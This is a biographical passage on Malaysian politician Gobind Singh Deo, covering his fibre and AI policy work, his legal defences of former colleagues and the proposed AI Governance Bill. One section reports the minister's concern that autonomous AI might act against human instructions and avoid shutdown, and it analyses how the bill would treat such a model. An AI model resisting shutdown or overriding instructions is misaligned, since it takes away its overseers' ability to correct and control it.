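The National Fiberisation and Connectivity Plan was meant to extend the network to homes and businesses that no fast line reached. Gobind announced in 2019 that the cabinet had approved it. Malaysiakini reported that the plan would cost RM21.6 billion from 2019 to 2023. According to *Everything you need to know about the National Fiberisation and Connectivity Plan* (Ker, 2019), about half, RM10 billion to RM11 billion, was to come from the Universal Service Provision Fund and the rest from commercial investment. The fund pays for services in areas that companies find unprofitable.

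The Commonwealth lists the plan's targets, which also included better mobile coverage along the Pan Borneo highway once builders had finished the road.

| Target | Due |
|---|---|
| Entry-level fixed broadband at 1% of gross national income per head | 2020 |
| Gigabit service in selected industrial areas | 2020 |
| At least 500 Mbps for all premises in state capitals and selected high-impact areas | 2021 |
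| Up to 500 Mbps for 20% of suburban and rural premises | 2022 |
| Fibre passing 70% of schools, hospitals, libraries, police stations and post offices | 2022 |
| Gigabit service in all state capitals | 2023 |
| Average speed of 30 Mbps in 98% of populated areas | 2023 |

Gobind left office in February 2020, before any of these dates, and that August the next government replaced the plan with its own, called Jendela. The plan's results are therefore a poor guide to his performance. He got a large programme costed and approved but had little time to carry it out.

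He also presented the fibre plan as a platform for 5G. Operators ran 5G trials during his term, including on the island of Langkawi, but no commercial service launched before he left office. Malaysian consumers still had no 5G service in March 2021, when GSMA's *Malaysia’s Internet Speeds Improve Even Before 5G is Launched* (2021) ranked the country's fixed broadband third in Southeast Asia.

Malaysia completed its move to digital television, which earlier governments had planned and postponed, while Gobind was minister. It switched off its last analogue transmitters on 31 October 2019, freeing frequencies that mobile networks could use.

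### The unpublished AI framework

Gobind first became involved in AI policy as communications minister. The Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency that worked with his ministry, began drafting a National AI Framework in 2018. The new framework was meant to extend a 2015 framework on big data, according to Malaysiakini's *MDEC to complete national AI framework by year-end* (2019).

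In April 2019 Karl Ng, MDEC's director of data economy, said the national AI framework would be ready for the cabinet by the end of the year. *National AI framework ready for cabinet by year-end* (Chan, 2019) listed its six parts: data, infrastructure and cybersecurity, awareness and adoption, talent, research and innovation, and AI governance. Ng explained its purpose mostly in terms of industry, saying he wanted more companies to use AI but there were few examples to show them. He would not say when the framework would take effect, because that depended on the cabinet.

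At a technology conference in Kuala Lumpur that September, Gobind said he would propose a national policy on data and AI to the cabinet. He called it "a top priority for my ministry", The Star's *Gobind's ministry working on a national data and AI policy* (2019) reported. He said most of the technology of the coming industrial revolution would depend on AI. The ministry was still consulting interested parties about their concerns, and he declined to give a date.

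Gobind announced a pilot scholarship scheme for research master's degrees in AI, according to Digital News Asia's *Malaysia working on data & AI policy* (2019). The scheme covered tuition fees and paid at least RM2,500 a month for up to two years, with industry, universities and MDEC sharing the cost.

The government fell five months later without having published the framework. Asia Society described it as "still unreleased" in an account of the AI roadmap that the science ministry drafted between December 2020 and March 2021. The roadmap built on MDEC's work, but responsibility for the main national document on AI had moved to the science ministry. Gobind's first attempt at AI policy produced training places and a draft framework, but no rules for companies or government departments that used AI.

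### The defence of Lim Guan Eng

Pakatan Harapan lost power on 24 February 2020, when Mahathir resigned and his party, Bersatu, left the coalition. Gobind returned to the opposition benches and to practising law, and became lead defence counsel for two former cabinet colleagues.

Lim Guan Eng had been chief minister of Penang until 2018 and then finance minister. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 over a plan for an undersea tunnel and highways in Penang worth RM6.34 billion. He pleaded not guilty to four charges, which The Malaysian Insight set out in January 2024:

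- He used his position as chief minister to obtain RM3.3 million in bribes between 2011 and 2017, for helping the businessman Zarul Ahmad Mohd Zulkifli's company to win the project.
- In March 2011, near a Kuala Lumpur hotel, he asked Zarul for 10 per cent of the profits.
- Two further charges accused him of causing the sale of two plots of state land, worth RM208.8 million, to companies allegedly linked to the tunnel.

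The defence, led by Gobind, concentrated on Zarul, the main prosecution witness. Zarul had given the MACC a statement for a separate case against another businessman, G. Gnanaraja. Lim's lawyers wanted to compare that statement with Zarul's evidence in the Sessions Court and, if the two conflicted, ask the judge to treat him as unreliable.

An MACC investigator later testified that the alleged RM3.3 million was handed over in cash, in stages, which left no direct banking trail. The Star's *Charge amended in Guan Eng trial* reported his or her evidence that the case relied on statements by Zarul and Gnanaraja, supported by other witnesses and records of cash withdrawals. If the judge disbelieved Zarul, the prosecution would lose a large part of its case on the bribery charges. The two land charges would depend less on his testimony, since a land sale leaves official records.

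Gobind joined the cabinet in December 2023, while the prosecution was still presenting its evidence, and did not see the challenge through. Haijan Omar, another of Lim's lawyers, told the New Straits Times that the team would keep to its strategy. Four weeks later Judge Azura Alwi ordered prosecutors to hand over 31 of the 108 pages of Zarul's statement and set two days in February for the challenge. The trial was still running in September 2026 (The Star, *Guan Eng trial*, 2026), and Gobind's younger brother Ramkarpal had by then joined the defence.

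### The defence of Syed Saddiq

Syed Saddiq Syed Abdul Rahman, the MP for Muar, had been Mahathir's youth and sports minister and the head of Armada, Bersatu's youth wing. Prosecutors first charged him in July 2021. The Malaysian Bar's *Circular No 254 2026* (2026) separates the case into two sets of events. He was charged with abetting criminal breach of trust by Rafiq Hakim Razali, Armada's assistant treasurer, over the withdrawal of RM1 million from the wing's bank account. He was also charged with one count of dishonest misappropriation and two of money laundering over the transfer to his own account of RM120,000 raised for his 2018 election campaign.

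The alleged breach of trust took place on 6 March 2020, less than two weeks after the government fell. Syed Saddiq denied all four charges, so the defence had to contest both Rafiq's dealings with the Armada money and the purpose of the RM120,000 transfer.

Gobind lost at trial. On 9 November 2023 the High Court convicted Syed Saddiq and sentenced him to seven years in prison, two strokes of the cane and a fine of RM10 million (The Star, *Two-to-one Federal Court ruling upholds Syed Saddiq's acquittal*, 2026). The press also reported a sentence of three years and one stroke, but this seems to cover only the breach-of-trust charge. When Gobind left the case a month later, an appeal was pending and another firm, Wong Kien Kheong, had taken it over.

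The Court of Appeal unanimously acquitted Syed Saddiq in June 2025, and the Federal Court upheld the acquittal by two votes to one on 13 July 2026. The appeal judges held that the prosecution had not proved abetment and that the evidence on misappropriation was not credible, according to Bernama's *Appeals Court Acquits Syed Saddiq Of Cbt, Misappropriation, Money Laundering Charges*. Other lawyers won that appeal, largely on the evidence from the trial at which Gobind had led the defence.

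### Party office and Damansara

Gobind's standing in the DAP rose while he was out of government. At the party congress on 20 March 2022, he came first in the central executive committee election with 1,782 votes, and the party then made him deputy national chairman. The new national chairman was Lim Guan Eng, who was also Gobind's legal client.

For the November 2022 general election, Gobind moved from Puchong to Damansara, where Tony Pua of the DAP had been the MP. Yeo Bee Yin kept Puchong for the party. Gobind won Damansara with 142,875 votes. Lim Si Ching of Gerakan, which had left Barisan Nasional for Perikatan Nasional, came second with 18,256, and Tan Gim Tuan of Barisan Nasional received 13,806.

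Gobind's majority of 124,619 was the largest in Malaysian history, in large part because Damansara had so many voters. Its three candidates received more than twice as many votes in total as Puchong's had in 2018. His lead also grew as a share of the valid vote, from 57 per cent in Puchong to 71 per cent in Damansara.

No coalition won a majority nationally. Anwar Ibrahim, whom Karpal's firm had once defended, became prime minister, leading a Unity Government of Pakatan Harapan and its old opponent, Barisan Nasional. Anwar left Gobind out of his first cabinet that December, despite Gobind's ministerial experience and party rank, but made Ramkarpal a deputy minister. For the next year Gobind sat as a government backbencher while defending Lim and Syed Saddiq against state prosecutors.

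## Minister of Digital since December 2023

Anwar made Gobind Minister of Digital in a cabinet reshuffle on 12 December 2023, after Gobind had spent a year on the government back benches. Gobind handed his trials to other lawyers. His ministry's laws on cybersecurity, personal data and data sharing have since come into force. The AI Governance Bill, which he has promoted since 2025, had not reached Parliament by 5 December 2026.

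### The split of the old ministry

In the reshuffle, Anwar split the Ministry of Communications and Digital, which Fahmi Fadzil had run, in two. Fahmi kept communications, including broadcasting, the MCMC and the Communications and Multimedia Act. Gobind was therefore no longer responsible for Section 233 of the Act, which he had left unamended in his first ministry.

Gobind took charge of MDEC, CyberSecurity Malaysia, the Department of Personal Data Protection and MYNIC, which runs the .my internet domain. He also took over the unit in the Prime Minister's Department that modernised government administration. It became the National Digital Department, making him responsible for the government's own digital services as well as policy towards industry.

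Gobind is the first Minister of Digital only in the sense that nobody before him had led a ministry devoted solely to digital affairs. Fahmi's title already included "Digital", and as communications minister Gobind had been responsible for some of the same areas.

His brother Ramkarpal, then deputy minister for law and institutional reform, resigned when he learned of Gobind's appointment, to avoid allegations of nepotism. He stayed on as an MP. Gobind's experience made him a strong candidate for the job, but the opposition could easily have attacked a government that included two brothers.

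### Laws on cybersecurity and data

Gobind took the Cyber Security Act through Parliament in early 2024, and it came into force that August. It applies to organisations that run critical computer systems in eleven sectors, including banking, energy, health care and government. These organisations must assess their risks every year, commission an audit at least every two years and report cyber incidents within hours. The Act also requires some cybersecurity firms to hold a licence. The agency that enforces the Act answers to the Prime Minister's Department, so Gobind does not control how strictly it does so.

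In July 2024, Parliament passed amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 that require companies to report data leaks to the data protection commissioner, and also to the people affected if significant harm is likely. The Act had not previously required companies to tell anyone about a leak. Many organisations must now appoint a data protection officer, and contractors that process data for others have their own security duties. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main principles rose from RM300,000 to RM1 million.

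Even after the amendments, the Personal Data Protection Act does not bind the federal and state governments, which is its biggest gap. The Data Sharing Act, in force since April 2025, made that gap more important by letting federal agencies request data from one another under common rules. The Data Sharing Act has its own safeguards, but citizens whose data moves between departments cannot rely on the rights they have against a company.

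The Star's *Govt examining two acts to establish national data commission, says Gobind* (2026) reported plans for a commission that would enforce rules on personal data, other sensitive information and AI. The commission would close the gap only if its powers extended to government departments.

Gobind also wants to put more public services on people's phones. On 24 November 2026 he proposed a single application for identity cards, passports, and birth and marriage certificates, according to Awani's *Kerajaan teliti pindaan undang-undang bagi pendigitalan kad pengenalan* (2026). People can already show a driving licence digitally, but the law does not yet allow this for identity cards, so the government is studying an amendment. The first phase gathers existing services in an app called MyGOV. The second adds payments, so that people can renew a passport online.

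### From the National AI Office to AI Malaysia

The science ministry still led on AI policy in September 2024, when it published national guidelines on AI ethics. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) notes that the guidelines were voluntary.

Gobind regained the lead on AI when the government set up the National AI Office (NAIO) under his ministry on 12 December 2024. The Ministry of Digital (2025) called it the "central coordinating unit for AI". NAIO drafted a plan for the rest of the decade, the *National AI Action Plan 2030* (National AI Office, 2025), and invited public comment until the end of November 2025.

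For its first year and a half, NAIO operated inside MyDIGITAL Corporation, another of the ministry's agencies. Gobind said that making it a permanent institution would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs, according to Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026). Anwar attended its launch as AI Malaysia in late July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026).

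Gobind said in August that AI Malaysia would need substantial funding to recruit experts and build infrastructure (Awani's *Belanjawan 2027* (2026)). The Dewan Rakyat approved RM1.362 billion for the whole ministry for 2027, slightly more than the RM1.359 billion for 2026. These totals do not show AI Malaysia's share, but a large increase in its funding would have to come from the ministry's other work or from elsewhere in government.

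### What the AI Governance Bill would do

NAIO published a consultation paper on the bill on 10 July 2026. The ministry has since finished a draft, which may differ from the July proposals, but those proposals are the fullest public account of the bill.

The rules proposed for the AI Governance Bill cover developers and deployers, which Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes in detail. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what an AI system can do, including a firm that adapts or modifies someone else's model. A deployer decides whether, where and how people use the system. One organisation can be both, and its responsibility depends on how much control it has.

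The bill would apply to systems sold, designed, developed or used in Malaysia, and to any system used by a deployer established there, even if the computers are abroad. It would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security.

Developers and deployers would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance. Heavier duties would depend on a system's risk tier.

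| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Prohibition |
| High | No such intent, but the system creates a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| Low | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard to the principles and good practice |

Harm includes death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and a breach of any written law, so the middle tier is very wide. A recruitment tool that might mishandle applicants' data could break a written law, which would put it in the same tier as a system that might kill someone. The definitions alone do not separate the two, but NAIO proposed weighing likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility, which should do so in practice.

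The top tier has the opposite problem. Because the ban depends on intent, a very dangerous system built for a good purpose would escape it. The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits a list of specific practices.

Developers and deployers would also have to report AI incidents, including near misses, and members of the public could complain directly. A new Central AI Authority would investigate, publish findings and recommend remedies. It could delegate powers to existing regulators with enough sector expertise. Rahmat Lim & Partners say the scheme would build on comparable reporting systems where regulators already have them. The authority would also run or oversee "sandboxes", in which firms could test products under supervision without immediately facing all the rules.

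Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat in June 2026 that the bill would complement existing law. Police, consumer agencies and sector regulators would keep their powers, and the government did not plan to control AI output directly, according to Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026). Bernama (2026) reported in February that he had called a strong legal framework essential for regulating AI-generated content. His June position is narrower and fits the 2023 division, which left online content with Fahmi. Bernama also reported that the government is reviewing the Evidence Act and the Contracts Act, both from 1950.

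### Gobind's reasons for a new law

Gobind's main argument is that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility has to rest with the people and organisations that develop, supply, operate or use it. He wants that responsibility to last for a system's whole life, because a safe system can become risky when somebody modifies it, connects it to another system or offers it to different users.

He also said on 22 June that existing laws can punish people who misuse deepfakes or steal an identity, but that the bill would deal with such risks at an early stage (Bernama).

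In October, closing his ministry's part of the budget debate, he added a reason that Malaysian ministers seldom give: the government recognised that autonomous AI might act against human instructions and avoid being shut down. Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026) reported that he attributed this concern to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

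The July proposals only partly address that danger. A model that resisted shutdown would not fall under the ban unless someone had meant it to cause harm. It would probably count as high-risk, which would require human oversight and monitoring. Near-miss reporting may be the most useful provision, since a developer who saw such behaviour in a test would have to report it before anyone was harmed. But the most capable models come from foreign companies, and the bill would not cover a model that its developer kept for internal use abroad.

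The ministry said developers of children's chatbots would have to build in content filters and carry out regular risk assessments (The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026)). On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the government was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses, including AI companions on which children might become emotionally dependent (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)). Emotional dependence is not among the four basic harms in the July paper, but that list is open-ended, so the final bill could add it.

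### A moving timetable

In July 2025, Gobind expected to bring AI legislation to Parliament by the second half of 2026 (Ramlan, *Govt to table AI regulatory framework by second half next year*, 2025). That November, he said the drafting was nearly complete (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025) and that the framework would go to the cabinet in June 2026 (The Sun Daily, *AI legislative framework to be presented in June 2026*, 2025).

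NAIO opened its consultation in July, after the June target had passed. In September, Gobind said he expected the AI Governance Bill to be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). On 24 November, he said the draft was finished and back with the ministry for comment but still needed cabinet approval, and that he expected to table it in the first quarter of 2027.

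If he keeps to that, the bill will arrive at most three months after the end of the period he first named, a short delay for a law of this scope. His November 2025 claim that the draft was nearly complete is harder to defend, because eight months later his officials were still asking the public how to define an AI system, a developer and a deployer.

### Objections to the bill

Businesses worry about how widely the bill would apply. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), by Access Partnership, a consultancy that advises technology companies, warned that the bill could cover foreign AI firms, cloud services and data centres, and that compliance could be onerous. It also noted that companies had only until 31 July to respond, three weeks after the paper appeared.

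Gobind had already answered in general terms in June, saying the law would be balanced, leave existing regulators in place, and support innovation through the sandboxes. Those assurances help small Malaysian firms more than foreign suppliers, which need to know which tier their products fall into. The complaint is reasonable because the high-risk tier is broad.

KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026) questioned whether governance was keeping up with the country's new AI infrastructure. It treated the plan to send the bill to the cabinet by mid-2026 as a somewhat encouraging sign, but the government then missed that date. It also welcomed MY-AI Standards, a platform for developing technical standards that Gobind had launched in March. Gobind has responded to concerns about pace by saying that the government must keep refining the bill to protect the public without holding back research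 and industry. Meanwhile, he relies on voluntary tools that can start before Parliament acts: the standards platform, a code of ethics and a testing initiative called MY-AISafe.

Civil society groups want stronger oversight. Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025) called for an independent AI safety body and a public registry of AI systems. The proposed Central AI Authority would partly meet the first request, though its independence will depend on who appoints and funds it. The two law firms' summaries of the July proposals include no public registry.

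### The AI Safety Institute and ASEAN

Gobind also announced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute in his November answer to Parliament. It would research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for all sectors that need them. He plans to place it under AI Malaysia.

AI Malaysia is a questionable home for the institute because it exists to spread the use of AI, and the institute could have to assess systems that its parent is promoting. The institute's work would also overlap with that of the Central AI Authority, which would supervise assessments and support testing, and perhaps with that of the planned data commission, which would enforce rules on AI. Companies cannot know whom they answer to until the government decides which body does what.

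A national institute would also support Malaysia's work in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which it chaired in 2025. Gobind's ministry hosted a regional AI summit in Kuala Lumpur that August, which it had announced in July (Ministry of Digital, 2025). Malaysia also promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network for member states to share research and expertise, and the region's leaders endorsed it at their October summit in Kuala Lumpur. The network has no power to regulate, and its value depends on what national bodies contribute. More than a year later, Malaysia's own institute was still in development.

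### Data centres

Gobind argues that Malaysia must build computing capacity before it can benefit from AI. On 5 December 2026 he compared this to building a national power grid, which needs heavy investment, expertise and safe laws before anyone can switch on a light (Awani's *Pembangunan pusat data penting untuk kuasai teknologi AI* (2026)). He expects start-ups and new industries to use the capacity. To help them find it, the government is developing a National AI Compute Exchange, which would track what is available in every data centre and coordinate demand from Malaysia and abroad.

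The comparison with a national grid is a fair argument for building early, but a grid serves the country's own households and firms, while a data centre in Malaysia can sell all its capacity to foreign customers. An exchange that matches supply with demand does not guarantee local start-ups a price they can afford. Gobind acknowledged the underlying problem in November, when he told reporters that the main question was whether Malaysia could earn a return on these investments.

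The most common objection to data centres is their use of electricity and water. Gobind replied in Parliament that the government would protect household supplies by encouraging investors to provide their own, and gave Google's US$15 billion investment as an example. He also said data centres must pay for 85 per cent of the power they apply for, whether they use it or not. This should discourage companies from reserving more than they need, and it protects the utility that builds the lines. But it does little to reduce consumption, because a centre saves nothing by using less than 85 per cent of the power it applied for. He did not describe a similar charge for water.

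Gobind said on 12 November that no existing mechanism would oblige a data centre operator to tell the authorities if a flood damaged its facility. The Cyber Security Act does not cover floods because they are not cyber incidents. Awani's *Kerajaan akan perketat syarat pelaporan untuk insiden pusat data* (2026) reported that he wants operators to disclose what happened, what they have done about it and which sectors it may affect. He and the investment minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, co-chair a task force that is studying the industry's problems.

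Some MPs are more concerned about the data itself. Chung (2026), in *Ahli Parlimen gesa kukuh kedaulatan data susulan risiko keselamatan*, reported that the opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal wanted a data sovereignty act. Syahredzan Johan, from Gobind's party, suggested either a separate bill or an omnibus one. Gobind had said in October that he favoured controls in proportion to the risk and the national interest, and a state-backed "sovereign AI cloud" for strategic information, while keeping Malaysia open to trade and cross-border cooperation. The cloud would protect the government's most sensitive data, but his position leaves open what rules would apply to data held by everyone else.

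### Party elections

Gobind had led the DAP in Selangor since December 2018. In the state party election of 10 November 2024, he failed to win one of the 15 committee places and lost the chairmanship. One interpretation was that the party was tiring of political dynasties.

At the party's national congress on 16 March 2025, Gobind came first in the central executive committee election with 2,785 votes, about a thousand more than in 2022. He also succeeded Lim Guan Eng as national chairman, a post Gobind's father had once held. Anwar kept him as Minister of Digital after the Selangor defeat and again in the December 2025 cabinet reshuffle.
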